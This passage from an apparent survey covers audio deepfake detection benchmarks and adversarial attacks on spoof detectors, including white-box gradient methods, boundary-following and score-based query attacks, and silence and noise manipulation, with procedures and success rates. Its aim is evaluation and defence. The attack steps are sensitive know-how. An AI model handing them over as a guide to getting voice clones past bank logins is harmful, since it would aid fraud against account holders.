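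Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, tested whether added silence makes detectors miss fakes by adding four seconds of it to each fake clip. They left the genuine clips and the threshold unchanged, so any increase in errors had to come from missed fakes. For a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019, silence at the end of each fake raised the detection cost, a weighted sum of the two error rates, from 0.004 to about 0.18. Silence at the start had a larger effect, but that result is harder to interpret because the detector processes only about four seconds of audio, and the added silence may have pushed most of the speech outside that window.

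Adding the ASVspoof 5 training set helped Rubio and colleagues somewhat, but silence at the end of a clip still raised the detection cost about fivefold, and silence at the start about seventeenfold. The ASVspoof 5 organisers had trimmed the silence from their evaluation clips, but in the training clips it still differed between genuine and fake speech.

Trimming silence during training and adding noise, echo and codec effects made the detector much less sensitive to silence. Silence at the end then raised the cost by only 39%, from 0.203 to about 0.28, but that starting cost was about fifty times as high as before. On this test set, the detector that relied on silence was still more accurate than the retrained one, even after the researchers exploited its weakness. An operator who saw only the 2019 results would have chosen it, but its accuracy fell more steeply on other test sets.

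### The Podonos benchmark

Detector vendors often advertise accuracy of around 99%, measured on test sets they chose themselves. Podonos, a speech evaluation company, instead scores every system in its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* on the same 4,524 English clips and keeps the correct labels private. Half the clips are genuine and half are fake, and they come in six file formats. The repository page, *Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, lists three public speech collections as the source of the genuine clips and about 25 text-to-speech and voice-cloning systems as the source of the fakes. Each detector has to use its default threshold, so Podonos reports the error rates on genuine and fake clips separately and gives no equal error rate.

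In the October 2026 release, the leader reached 99.93% and 13 of the 28 systems were above 95%. The full table appears in a report by the winning vendor, Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. A selection of rows gives an idea of the range:

| System | Accuracy | False alarms | Missed fakes | Clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
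| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% |
| deetech.ai | 99.56% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Pindrop | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Corsound AI | 87.79% | 1.0% | 23.1% | 14.3% |
| Hive | 83.53% | 2.4% | 30.5% | 0% |
| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% | 17.2% |
| NII AntiDeepfake | 70.47% | 0.4% | 58.6% | 0% |
| AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019 | 48.17% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 0% |

AASIST, which had an equal error rate of about 1% on the 2019 challenge data, did no better than chance here. AASIST3, a related model trained on the newer ASVspoof 5 data, still missed 98.4% of the fakes.

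The accuracy column can also make a detector look worse than it is. NII AntiDeepfake, an open research model, missed more than half the fakes but flagged only 0.4% of genuine clips. It can therefore tell many fakes from real speech, and a stricter threshold might have caught far more of them with a modest increase in false alarms. AASIST flagged genuine and fake clips at nearly the same rate, so the choice of threshold does not explain its result as easily. One downloadable model, pellav2, reached 95.82% accuracy, so it would be wrong to conclude from the ranking that only commercial products work.

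The leading scores warrant some caution. Podonos ran three of the commercial detectors itself, through their APIs, but has since retired that system. Vendors that joined later, including Neural Defend, ran their own models on the clips and sent in the predictions. Podonos can check those predictions but not how a vendor produced them. Each vendor also sees its result before deciding whether to publish it, so bad results may never appear.

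The genuine clips are another weak point, because they come from collections that any developer can download. Earlier ASVspoof challenges took their genuine speech from one such collection, VCTK. A detector trained on the same recordings may accept them more readily than a stranger's voice. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing detectors on several kinds of genuine speech for a more balanced result. A score of 99.93% on these clips is weak evidence of how often a detector would mistake real callers for fakes, though none of this shows that any vendor cheated.

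### Three other benchmarks

*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), which is broader than Podonos, compared 18 systems on 14 datasets and found that many had high equal error rates on data unlike their training data. The leading systems have since improved a great deal. Modulate (2026), a vendor, reported first place on 19 August with an average equal error rate of 1.104%.

An average of this kind favours the detectors, because each dataset can have its own ideal threshold. The arena also reports a pooled rate, with one threshold for all the data, which is closer to how a service operates. The two measures rank some detectors differently. Resemble AI's detector came second on the pooled rate and third on the average, and Hiya's did the reverse.

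ASVspoof 5 is a harder test than its predecessors. Its genuine speech comes from a collection of more than 4,000 speakers using many different devices, while earlier editions used about 100 speakers recorded in an anechoic chamber. The people who built the fakes could also try them on surrogate detectors and tune their generators accordingly. Such fakes are a borderline case under the definition at the start of this section, because their makers had detectors in mind but did not alter the finished audio, except in the attacks with an adversarial filter.

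In the challenge results that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, AASIST had an equal error rate of 29.12%. The best entry that used only the official training data reached 8.61%, and the best with outside data and pretrained models reached 2.59%. By November 2026, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reported 0.14% on the same evaluation data, compared with 0.38% to 0.79% for four other commercial detectors. The later systems did not have to follow the challenge's rules on training data, so these figures do not fairly compare the designs. They do show that the best detectors now easily catch fakes that defeated the standard ones in 2024.

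Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains fakes that people actually circulated in 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio. According to Singh and colleagues, audio detectors' AUC was about half what it had been on earlier benchmarks. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine clip, so 0.5 is chance, and a near-perfect detector that lost half its AUC would be guessing. The result was a fair warning about the detectors of that time, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it does not describe today's leading detectors.

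### From a high score to a guarded account

A bank choosing a detector for its voice login might reason as follows:

1. The detector labels nearly every clip in an independent benchmark correctly.
2. The generators, genuine speech and sound quality in the benchmark resemble what the login will receive.
3. The detector returns a verdict on every recording.
4. Attackers send typical fakes and do not pick the ones most likely to pass.
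5. Therefore the detector will stop nearly all fakes at the login and turn away few customers.

This conclusion matters because speaker verification offers little protection against clones. Hong and colleagues set a verifier so strictly that it accepted only 0.01% of impostors, then tested it with cloned voices. It accepted 82.7% of the clones from one generator, 56.2% from another and 43.1% from a third. They describe the systems they tested as commercial, but the verifier was a single research model, ECAPA-TDNN, trained on a public dataset, so a bank's verifier might do better. Still, the clones came from only 20 minutes of speech per person, which an attacker could easily find if the target has a podcast.

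The best Podonos entries label nearly every clip correctly, though the rest of the argument is open to doubt. Selvarajan and colleagues calculate that the leading entry's three errors in 4,524 clips are consistent with a true error rate of 0.02% to 0.20% on similar material.

**Generator coverage.** A benchmark averages over generators, so a detector can score well while missing every fake from one generator, and an attacker needs only that one. Suppose 25 generators each supply the same number of fakes, and a detector catches every fake from 24 of them and none from the last. It misses 4% of the fakes, so with no false alarms its accuracy on a balanced test is 98%.

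Podonos does not publish results for each generator, so a buyer cannot see whether a system that scores 98% has such a gap. The leader missed at most one fake in total, so it cannot have one among these 25 generators unless a generator supplied almost no clips. That result does not show how it would perform on generators released after the test, and King counts fakes from a new type of generator as a fundamental problem for detection. A bank therefore needs to know how quickly the vendor tests and retrains on new generators, as well as its latest score.

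**Telephone audio.** Many voice logins work over the phone. A traditional call carries roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz, which would remove high-frequency traces like those of MeloTTS. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) adds that telephone codecs, and the methods phone networks use to hide lost packets, distort the traces that detectors rely on. Podonos has prepared two telephone versions of its clips but had published no results for them as of November 2026. According to Modulate, Speech DF Arena does not measure end-to-end narrowband calls.

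Selvarajan and colleagues report that the same detector was at least 99.69% accurate in all 12 codec and telephone conditions of ASVspoof 5. Those conditions vary the codec and bandwidth but do not include a loudspeaker, a room or the faults of a live network. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* used real calls, both injecting fakes and playing them through a loudspeaker into two models of smartphone. It found that training on such material improved accuracy by 39% in a laboratory test and 57% on a real-world benchmark, more than switching to a larger model did. A bank that takes phone calls should therefore ask how accurate a detector is on real calls.

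Podonos scores each system only on the clips that system accepts. Reality Defender rejected 17.2%, including everything shorter than 1.5 seconds, and Hiya rejected 2.3%. Hiya missed 1.2% of the fakes it scored. If half of its rejected clips were fakes and a login let them all through, the share of fakes that got past would rise to about 3.5%. An attacker who noticed that the login accepts rejected clips could do much better by sending only clips that the detector rejects. The login should treat a rejection as a failed attempt and ask for a longer recording. Some real customers would then have to record again, and the benchmark's false-alarm rate does not count them.

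The fakes in Podonos do not change in response to a verdict, but attackers can discard a clone that fails and try another generator, another sample of the victim's voice or another sentence. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the chance per attempt is 0.04%, roughly the miss rate of the leading detector in Podonos if it missed one fake, that falls to about 4%. Real attempts are not independent, since a detector that recognises one generator will probably keep recognising it. But attackers can also learn which generator works and keep using it, so the average miss rate is a poor guide to the danger.

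Some contests now include teams that try to evade the detectors. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes one, ImageCLEF 2026, in which some entries are fakes and others are detectors. Each team that enters fakes produces 480 utterances in the voices of 16 speakers, and its score is audio quality multiplied by success at evading the detectors. The detectors are secret, so a team that tunes its fakes against one design may fail against the rest. At a public endpoint, by contrast, an attacker can open an account and test fakes on the detector they need to pass.

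## Small changes computed from the model itself

If the detector rejects a fake recording, the attacker can alter it instead of generating another. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which small change will raise the detector's score the most. This change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the attack is white-box because the calculation uses the model's parameters. Researchers discovered such perturbations while studying image classifiers, and the three standard methods of computing them come from the same field.

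### The attacker's problem

Let *v* be a fake recording, written as a list of samples between −1 and 1. The detector catches it, so its score *s*(*v*) is below the threshold τ. As Kayhan and Yan define the attack, the attacker looks for a list of changes *d*, one for each sample, such that

*s*(*v* + *d*) ≥ τ and ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε

where ‖*d*‖ is the size of the change and ε is the budget, the largest size allowed. Without a budget, the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could "change" the fake into a genuine recording of somebody else. The budget is there to preserve the words and the voice.

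*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual ways of measuring the size of a change. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single sample. The energy norm is √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + …), where *d*₁, *d*₂, … are the changes to the individual samples.

Kayhan and Yan allow changes of up to 0.005 under the maximum norm and 1.0 under the energy norm. In a four-second clip of 64,000 samples, changing every sample by 0.005 gives an energy norm of 0.005 × √64,000, or about 1.26, so the two budgets permit a similar amount of energy. The energy budget also lets the attacker concentrate the change in a short burst, for example by changing 1,600 consecutive samples (a tenth of a second) by 0.025 each and leaving the rest of the clip untouched. The maximum norm rules out that burst because it limits the change in each sample to 0.005.

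An ordinary WAV file stores each sample as a 16-bit whole number, with 32,768 steps between silence and full scale. A change of 0.005 is about 164 steps, so rounding the altered samples to the nearest step hardly affects it.

### Why small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear detector, which multiplies each sample by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 64,000 weights, some positive and some negative, each with a magnitude of 0.001. The attacker raises every sample with a positive weight by 0.005 and lowers every sample with a negative weight by 0.005. Each change adds only 0.000005 to the score, but together they add

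64,000 × 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.32

A fake that scored 0.30 now scores 0.62, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5.

Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. If the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether each sample goes up or down, most of the effects cancel out. The score typically moves by

√64,000 × 0.001 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0013

which is about 250 times less. A detector can therefore be very tolerant of ordinary noise and still change its verdict after a calculated change that is no larger.

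Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this explanation for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The combined effect grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one input stays the same. Audio has 16,000 inputs per second at the usual sampling rate. In the linear example, doubling the length of the clip would double the effect of the calculated change but increase that of the random one by only about 40%.

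Real detectors are not linear, and the linear explanation is disputed. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends, and Goodfellow and colleagues' account assumes that a small perturbation stays within one piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found it false, with more bends in the direction of the attack than in random directions. However, Carlini and Wagner found that a network's output for the target class rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. Both findings can hold if the bends are slight. The linear example shows how tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but it cannot predict how far a particular detector's score will move.

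### Three ways to compute the change

A neural network has no single weight for each sample, so the attacker uses the gradient, a list with one number per sample giving how fast the score would rise if that sample increased slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm developers use to train networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass. The attacker adjusts the audio and keeps the parameters fixed, the reverse of what a developer does in training.

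The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

*v*′ = *v* + ε · sign(∇*s*(*v*))

Here ∇*s*(*v*) is the gradient, and "sign" means that samples with a positive gradient go up by ε and those with a negative gradient go down by ε. Published versions usually use the gradient of the training loss rather than the score, with the same aim. For a linear detector, this step is the best possible change under the maximum norm. In a deeper network, the gradient is accurate only close to the original recording, so one large step may go past the point where the score stops rising.

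Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness. In terms of the score, each step is

*v*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*v*ₜ + α · sign(∇*s*(*v*ₜ)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings the recording back within the budget. With a budget of 0.005 and a step of 0.001, the procedure is:

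1. Compute the gradient for the current version of the recording.
2. Move each sample by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score.
3. If a sample is now more than 0.005 from its original value, set it back to that limit.
4. Repeat, for example 20 times.

A sample can reach its limit in five steps. Later steps can move it back if changes to other samples have reversed the effect of changing it. Under the energy norm, the attacker moves along the gradient instead of its sign, and scales down the whole perturbation whenever it exceeds the budget.

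Projected gradient descent can get stuck at a change that no small step improves but that is not the best available, so attackers run it from several random starting points within the budget and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. Their evidence came from small image classifiers and does not exclude rare, better solutions, so a detector that withstands projected gradient descent has passed a serious test but may still be vulnerable to other changes within the budget.

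The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. For a detector with one output for each class, it minimises

‖*d*‖² + *c* · *f*(*v* + *d*)

where

*f*(*x*) = max(*Z*ₛₚₒₒ𝒻(*x*) − *Z*_bona fide(*x*), −κ)

The two *Z* terms are the detector's raw outputs for "spoofed" and "bona fide". *f* is positive while the spoofed output is higher, and it falls as the fake gets closer to passing. Once the bona fide output leads by κ, increasing the lead doesn't reduce *f* any further. With κ at zero, the fake only just passes. A larger κ gives it a margin, which makes it more likely to work on other models too.

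The constant *c* sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. If it is too low, the recording hardly changes and the attack fails, and if it is too high, the attack succeeds with a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner search for the lowest value that works, running a separate optimisation for each value they try. Kayhan and Yan fixed *c* at 1, set κ to 10 and ran 200 steps, which is quicker but may leave larger perturbations than necessary.

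### Whether anyone would hear it

Papers often describe these perturbations as imperceptible, but a small number for ε does not establish that. Suppose the speech has a root-mean-square level, a measure of its average strength, of 0.05. If every sample changes by 0.005, the perturbation is

20 × log₁₀(0.05 / 0.005) = 20 decibels

below the speech. It has a tenth of the speech's amplitude, which may well be audible. It also continues through the pauses, where there is no speech to cover it. The same perturbation in a recording ten times as loud would be 40 decibels down and much harder to notice.

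Decibel figures from different papers may not be comparable. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), an attack on speech recognition, compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the original. If the speech in the example peaks at 0.5, the perturbation is 40 decibels below the speech by that measure instead of 20, although the sound is identical.

Research on speech recognisers gives a rough idea of what listeners notice. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences, calls a maximum change of 500 steps on the 16-bit scale, or about 0.015, "fairly perceptible". It cites earlier work in which attackers limited the change to between 100 and 400 steps to keep it inconspicuous. Kayhan and Yan's 164 steps are within that range, but the attackers' choice of limits doesn't show that listeners failed to hear the changes.

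Some perturbations remain audible even when the attacker tries to hide them. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) used masking, the tendency of a loud sound to cover quieter ones at nearby frequencies. Its robust examples also had to work after being played in a room. Listeners who compared these examples with clean audio picked out the original 89% of the time, compared with 97% for examples made without masking. An attacker who uploads a file does not need it to work after playback, and can probably make a quieter change.

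A direct test is to ask people. *Dompteur* (2021) used MUSHRA, a standard method in which listeners compare several versions of a recording, including an unlabelled copy of the original, with the original and rate them. Automatic quality measures are cheaper but less dependable. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) compared existing measures with the judgements of 200 volunteers and concluded that researchers needed one closer to human hearing. That study used music, so its results may not apply exactly to speech.

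How noticeable the change can be depends on who hears the file. In an automated voice login, there may be no listener, and an employee who plays the recording later may blame a faint hiss on a bad microphone. A clip meant to fool the public has to sound clean. In both cases, the words and the voice have to stay recognisable, or getting past the detector gains the attacker nothing.

### The first attacks on spoof detectors

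Liu, Wu and colleagues were the first to demonstrate these attacks on spoof detectors, in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019). They built three networks modelled on strong entries to the 2019 ASVspoof challenge. Before the attack, the networks had equal error rates between 3.9% and 6.2%.

With the largest budget, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, raised those rates to between 48% and 52%, about the level of guessing. Projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps, raised them to between 87% and 93%. A rate above 50% means that the detector scores most fakes higher than most genuine speech. With a smaller budget, the single-step method raised the rates to between 25% and 37%, and the repeated one to between 54% and 74%.

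These detectors worked on a spectrum, a table of the recording's power at each frequency and moment. Liu and colleagues altered the spectrum and then rebuilt the sound from it. Their budgets of 0.1, 1 and 5 are therefore in units of log power and can't be compared with a budget of 0.005 on the waveform. Their formula also pushes any recording, fake or genuine, away from its correct label. If they applied it to both, part of the increase came from altered genuine clips, which someone submitting fakes would not control.

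They did run a listening test with their strongest setting. Five people heard 50 pairs of original and altered clips and said which clip in each pair matched a reference. The listeners were right 48.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If everyone judged every pair, that makes 250 answers and a margin of error of about six percentage points. The listeners could not reliably hear the difference, though the test was too small to rule out a slight ability to hear it.

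### Twelve detectors on five datasets

In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025) tested a much wider range of detectors, six that took the raw waveform and six that took spectrograms, which are spectra laid out as images. They trained the detectors on three datasets and tested them on those and two more, ASVspoof 5 and WaveFake.

The raw-waveform detectors had an average equal error rate of 30% before any attack. Random noise raised it to 47%, the fast gradient sign method to 62% and projected gradient descent to 87%. The 30% average is high mainly because the detectors did badly on some datasets. On ASVspoof 2019, projected gradient descent raised the average from 10% to 80%, so the attack also works on a dataset where the detectors normally do well.

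For the spectrogram detectors, the average went from 19% to 62% under projected gradient descent. They may be harder to attack, but the comparison between the two families is unreliable because some of these results cannot be right as printed. For one detector on the 2019 data, the table lists an equal error rate of 24% and an AUC of 0.51. At the threshold where both error rates are 24%, the detector flags 76% of fakes and passes 76% of genuine clips. Every flagged fake ranks as more suspicious than every genuine clip that passes. These make up 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%, of all pairs of one fake and one genuine clip, so the AUC must be at least 0.58. Several other entries have the same problem.

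The sound quality is also uncertain. Projected gradient descent used budgets from 0.003 to 0.06, and the fast gradient sign method used budgets up to 0.2. For speech at a level of 0.05, the largest of these perturbations could be louder than the voice. Uddin and colleagues measured distortion only at the smallest budgets, and used two numerical measures instead of listeners. The mean squared errors they reported are hard to interpret. A maximum change of 0.001 cannot produce an error above 0.000001 on the waveform, but the reported errors are more than a thousand times larger, so the researchers must have used some other scale.

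### The October 2026 results

Kayhan and Yan's experiment is easier to interpret because they attacked only fakes and kept the budgets fixed. They downloaded three detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 and attacked 600 fakes that the detectors had classified correctly. Each result below is the attack success rate followed by the equal error rate after the attack, with no defence in place.

| Detector | Equal error rate before | Projected gradient descent, maximum norm | Projected gradient descent, energy norm | Carlini–Wagner |
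|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.17% | 94.0% / 61.92% | 94.5% / 49.42% | 95.0% / 46.50% |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.25% | 73.2% / 21.04% | 91.2% / 26.47% | 97.9% / 20.70% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 2.17% | 82.5% / 57.49% | 97.8% / 50.08% | 100.0% / 38.47% |

In the last column for RawGAT-ST, a graph network related to AASIST, nearly 98% of the altered fakes passed, but the equal error rate rose only to about 21%. Both figures can be true because the success rate counts fakes that pass the threshold set before the attack, whereas the equal error rate is calculated with a threshold that can change afterwards. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, most genuine speech scores around 3, and the altered fakes score 0.7. Every fake passes, but raising the threshold to 1 would catch them all.

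A running service has a fixed threshold, so the attack success rate describes its vulnerability better than the equal error rate does. The lower equal error rate shows only that these fakes scored lower than most genuine speech. The operator could raise the threshold after noticing an attack, but the classifier would then flag more genuine speech as fake, and a white-box attacker could aim for the new threshold.

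RawGAT-ST seems harder to attack than the other two detectors. Kayhan and Yan adjusted the number of steps for each detector, aiming for similar success rates, and under the maximum norm they used 100 steps against RawGAT-ST and 20 against the others. Attacks on RawGAT-ST still had the lowest success rate. The study measured error rates and not sound quality, so it doesn't show how many of the successful fakes would have sounded suspicious to a listener.

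All three detectors are old by 2026 standards. The public version of AASIST did no better than chance on the Podonos clips, and Jung and colleagues' model page lists an equal error rate of 43% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of public figures. An attacker today could often get an unaltered fake past that detector, so altering the audio matters more against detectors that catch modern fakes.

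### Newer detectors and usable fakes

*MixedTruth* (October 2026) tested two newer designs. Nes2Net-X builds on a large pretrained speech model. TruMix, the study's own detector, separates the voice from the background sound and judges whether each is synthetic. The researchers ran 4,000 attacks at each setting, using 20 steps of projected gradient descent, and counted an attack as successful only if the detector classified the whole recording as genuine.

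With the perturbation limited to 0.0005, a tenth of Kayhan and Yan's limit, the attack succeeded against TruMix 75% of the time. This rose to 95% at 0.002, where the perturbation was about 35 decibels quieter than the recording. TruMix was far more accurate than Nes2Net-X on unaltered audio, but the same attack at 0.002 fooled Nes2Net-X only 62% of the time, so accuracy on ordinary recordings is a poor guide to resistance.

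Even the 62% figure made Nes2Net-X look more robust than it is. AutoAttack raised it to 87% at the same budget. It combines several methods because a single attack may fail through its own weakness, even when the model is not robust.

*MixedTruth* also counted how many altered recordings remained usable, meaning that they fooled the detector, kept at least about 80% of the words and of the similarity to the speaker's voice, and had a perturbation at least 20 decibels below the recording. For TruMix at 0.002, only 27% met every condition. The study concludes that changing the detector's verdict is much easier than producing a convincing fake.

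The 27% is probably too low. To check the words, the researchers ran a speech recogniser on the altered recording and compared its output with the correct transcript, not with its output for the unaltered recording. The average word score was only 61% even at the smallest budget, where the perturbation was 45 decibels down, and fell to 55% when the budget was eight times larger. Something other than the perturbation was evidently causing errors, most likely the background sounds the researchers had mixed into many of the clips. A person might have understood far more of the words.

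### Attackers who do not have the parameters

In all these experiments, the attacker has the model's parameters. A customer of an HTTP service does not, and so cannot directly compute the gradient of a private model. A 95% success rate under those conditions therefore does not by itself show that a bank should be concerned.

The model may not be private. Dowerah and colleagues list public code for at least nine of the detectors they compare, and DeepFense's *HABLA Dataset Trained models* page gives access to more than 455 pretrained ones. Researchers routinely start from such downloads. *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (2026) used the released versions of five detectors, including RawNet2 and AASIST. *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), which deals with keeping a deployed detector up to date, initialised its AASIST model with the trained parameters that AASIST's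 developers published.

If a service runs a public checkpoint unchanged, attackers have everything they need except its threshold and audio preprocessing. It is unknown how many services do this, because the number of downloadable models doesn't show what companies run. A serious vendor is more likely to fine-tune a public speech model on its own data. The attacker then has only a similar model, and the attack works only if a perturbation computed on that model also fools the vendor's detector. Vendors can also expose their detector's parameters, for example by including it in a phone app.

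The other answer is that a defence should be tested against an attacker with full access, because if it holds against that attacker, it should also hold against one with less. Kayhan and Yan follow Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Secrecy can fail through a leak or a dishonest employee, and the operator may not find out.

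Researchers have overestimated defences before because they tested them against weak attacks. Defensive distillation, which trains an image classifier on another network's outputs, reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried.

The white-box success rate indicates roughly how bad an attack could be, but it doesn't predict how well a defence will work against outsiders with less access. A defence that fails against an attacker with the gradient may stop one who has only a few queries and no similar model. For an operator choosing between two defences, performance against the weaker attacker can matter more than performance with the parameters exposed. The operator therefore needs separate tests with the access that outsiders really have.

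An operator has the parameters of its own detector, so it can run the white-box test before release. The test should use the threshold that the service will apply and send the altered files through the same decoding, resampling and cropping as a customer's upload. Reporting the attack's success rate at several limits on perturbation size, with a listening test for each, would show how much an attacker has to degrade a recording to get it past the detector.

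## Searching for a flipped verdict through the endpoint's answers

An attacker without the model's parameters can still submit a recording and see how the model responds. In a query attack, the attacker alters the audio and uses each response to choose the next alteration. An attacker who sends one voice clone after another until one passes is only guessing, unless they use the failures to choose what to send next.

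### Scores and verdicts

The earlier linear detector, with 64,000 weights, gave a fake a score of 0.30 when it needed 0.5 to pass. This time, the attacker does not know which weights are positive. They raise one sample by 0.005 and submit the result. If the score rises to 0.300005, they keep the change, and if it falls to 0.299995, they lower that sample instead. Each query shows them which way to change one sample, and after 40,000 queries the fake passes. An attacker with the parameters would get the same information from a single backward pass.

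If the endpoint returns only a verdict, those tests reveal nothing, because a change of 0.000005 cannot close a gap of 0.2. The answer is "spoofed" whether the change helped or not.

A score with three decimal places can take about 1,000 values, so it can carry up to ten bits of information. A verdict carries at most one bit, and much less when the attacker can predict it. If 99 out of 100 attempts fail, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average.

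### Following the boundary

Verdicts are much more informative when a recording is right at the threshold. If the linear detector scored a recording at exactly 0.5, raising one sample would either leave the verdict at "bona fide" or flip it to "spoofed", which would reveal the sign of that sample's weight. Boundary-following attacks make use of this. They start with a recording that already passes, such as genuine speech by someone else, and move it towards the fake:

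1. Blend the passing recording with the fake and find the mix at which the verdict flips. By halving the interval each time, ten queries can locate this point to within a thousandth of the distance between the two.
2. Submit many slightly different versions of that mix. Comparing the versions that pass with those that fail shows roughly which direction raises the score.
3. Move a little in that direction, then back towards the fake until the verdict is about to flip again.
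4. Repeat, so that the recording gets closer to the fake but still passes.

The recording passes from the start, so a high success rate means little. The attacker uses the queries to make it sound like the intended fake. *MixedTruth* shows that this can be slow. It tested HopSkipJump, a well-known boundary-following attack, against its TruMix detector on 2,000 recordings. The attacker saw only TruMix's label, and a usable result had to meet the conditions on words, voice and noise described in the previous section.

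| Queries | Verdict flipped | Recording's level above the perturbation | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | −1.2 decibels | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 4.0 decibels | 5.25% |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 9.0 decibels | 9.75% |

After 100 queries, the perturbation was louder than the recording. The usable share after 5,000 queries also depended heavily on which part of the audio was fake. It was 23.5% when the speech was genuine and only the background was synthetic, but 0.5% for synthetic speech without a background, the case closest to a voice clone. Most recordings in that last group would have failed on noise alone, even without the study's strict test of the words, because the perturbation still had almost three-quarters of the speech's amplitude.

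Attackers may be able to send more queries than that. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) states that verdict-only attacks need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021), Zheng, Jiang and colleagues attacked commercial speaker recognition services from Microsoft and Jingdong using only their final decisions. Their method, Occam, divides the recording's samples into groups and optimises the groups in turn. It succeeded every time, with about 10,000 queries per recording.

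Two earlier score-based attacks on speaker recognition needed about 5,000 and 7,500 queries. The targets differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that withholding the score increases the number of queries an attack needs without making it impossible. Occam's perturbations averaged about a fifth of the recording's amplitude and were probably audible. The services identified speakers rather than detecting fakes, so the result does not show how many queries a spoof detector would withstand.

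### Keeping the changes that help

Even a very simple search can work when the endpoint returns scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?*, tested an attack called SimBA on four detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. SimBA picks some of a recording's samples at random and moves each slightly up or down. It keeps the change if this lowers the detector's confidence that the recording is fake. Otherwise, it tries the opposite change and discards that too if it doesn't help.

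On 100 fakes from ASVspoof 2019, the attack succeeded almost every time against RawNet2 and about 60% of the time against AASIST, its lighter variant and RawGAT-ST. On two datasets that the detectors had not been trained on, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues picked the clips at random and counted every one that ended up passing, so the success rate on those two datasets probably includes fakes that would have passed unaltered.

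The evidence on sound quality is weaker. Listeners judged whether the altered clip and the original sounded like the same person, so a clip with an obvious hiss could pass. All twelve of SimBA's average ratings also match those for one of the white-box attacks in the same study to three decimal places. One table is probably an accidental copy of the other, so the ratings are not reliable evidence of how SimBA's output sounded.

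### Silence and background noise

SimBA has tens of thousands of audio samples in a recording to adjust. An attacker who knows what detectors tend to rely on can search over a few numbers instead. SiFDetectCracker, a 2023 attack, changes only the background noise and the silence before and after the speech. These are speaker-irrelevant features (the "SiF" in the name), which should not affect whether a detector classifies the voice as human.

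The search in *Yes, I Am Human*, by Hai, Liu and colleagues, runs in rounds. In each round, the attack makes a batch of versions with slightly different noise and silence, gets a score for each, and shifts the noise towards the versions that did better. If several rounds fail, it varies the noise more widely and then changes the length of the silence.

They tested the attack on 195 fakes from ASVspoof 2019. The middle columns below give its success rate when it could change only one of the two features.

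| Detector | Noise only | Silence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep4SNet | 87.0% | 2.0% | 88.5% |
| RawNet2 | 19.5% | 62.5% | 80.4% |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.5% | 49.7% | 75.8% |
| RawPC-Darts | 10.2% | 70.2% | 84.1% |

Deep4SNet turns the audio into a histogram of sample values, which discards their order, so the length of the silence hardly affects it. The other three process the waveform in order and are much more sensitive to silence. Rubio and colleagues likewise found that detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 use silence as a cue. Hai and colleagues traced the cue to the dataset, where text-to-speech fakes have less silence around the speech than genuine recordings. When they trimmed the silence from the whole dataset and retrained AASIST, its equal error rate rose from 1.13% to 24.45%.

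An attacker may not need to query the detector to exploit such a cue. King describes two simple methods from 2022 as highly effective: adding noise to the whole recording, and replacing digital silence with the recorded sound of a quiet room. SiFDetectCracker's 82.2% average success rate therefore reflects both the search and a known weakness in one training set.

### Quiet parts of the spectrum

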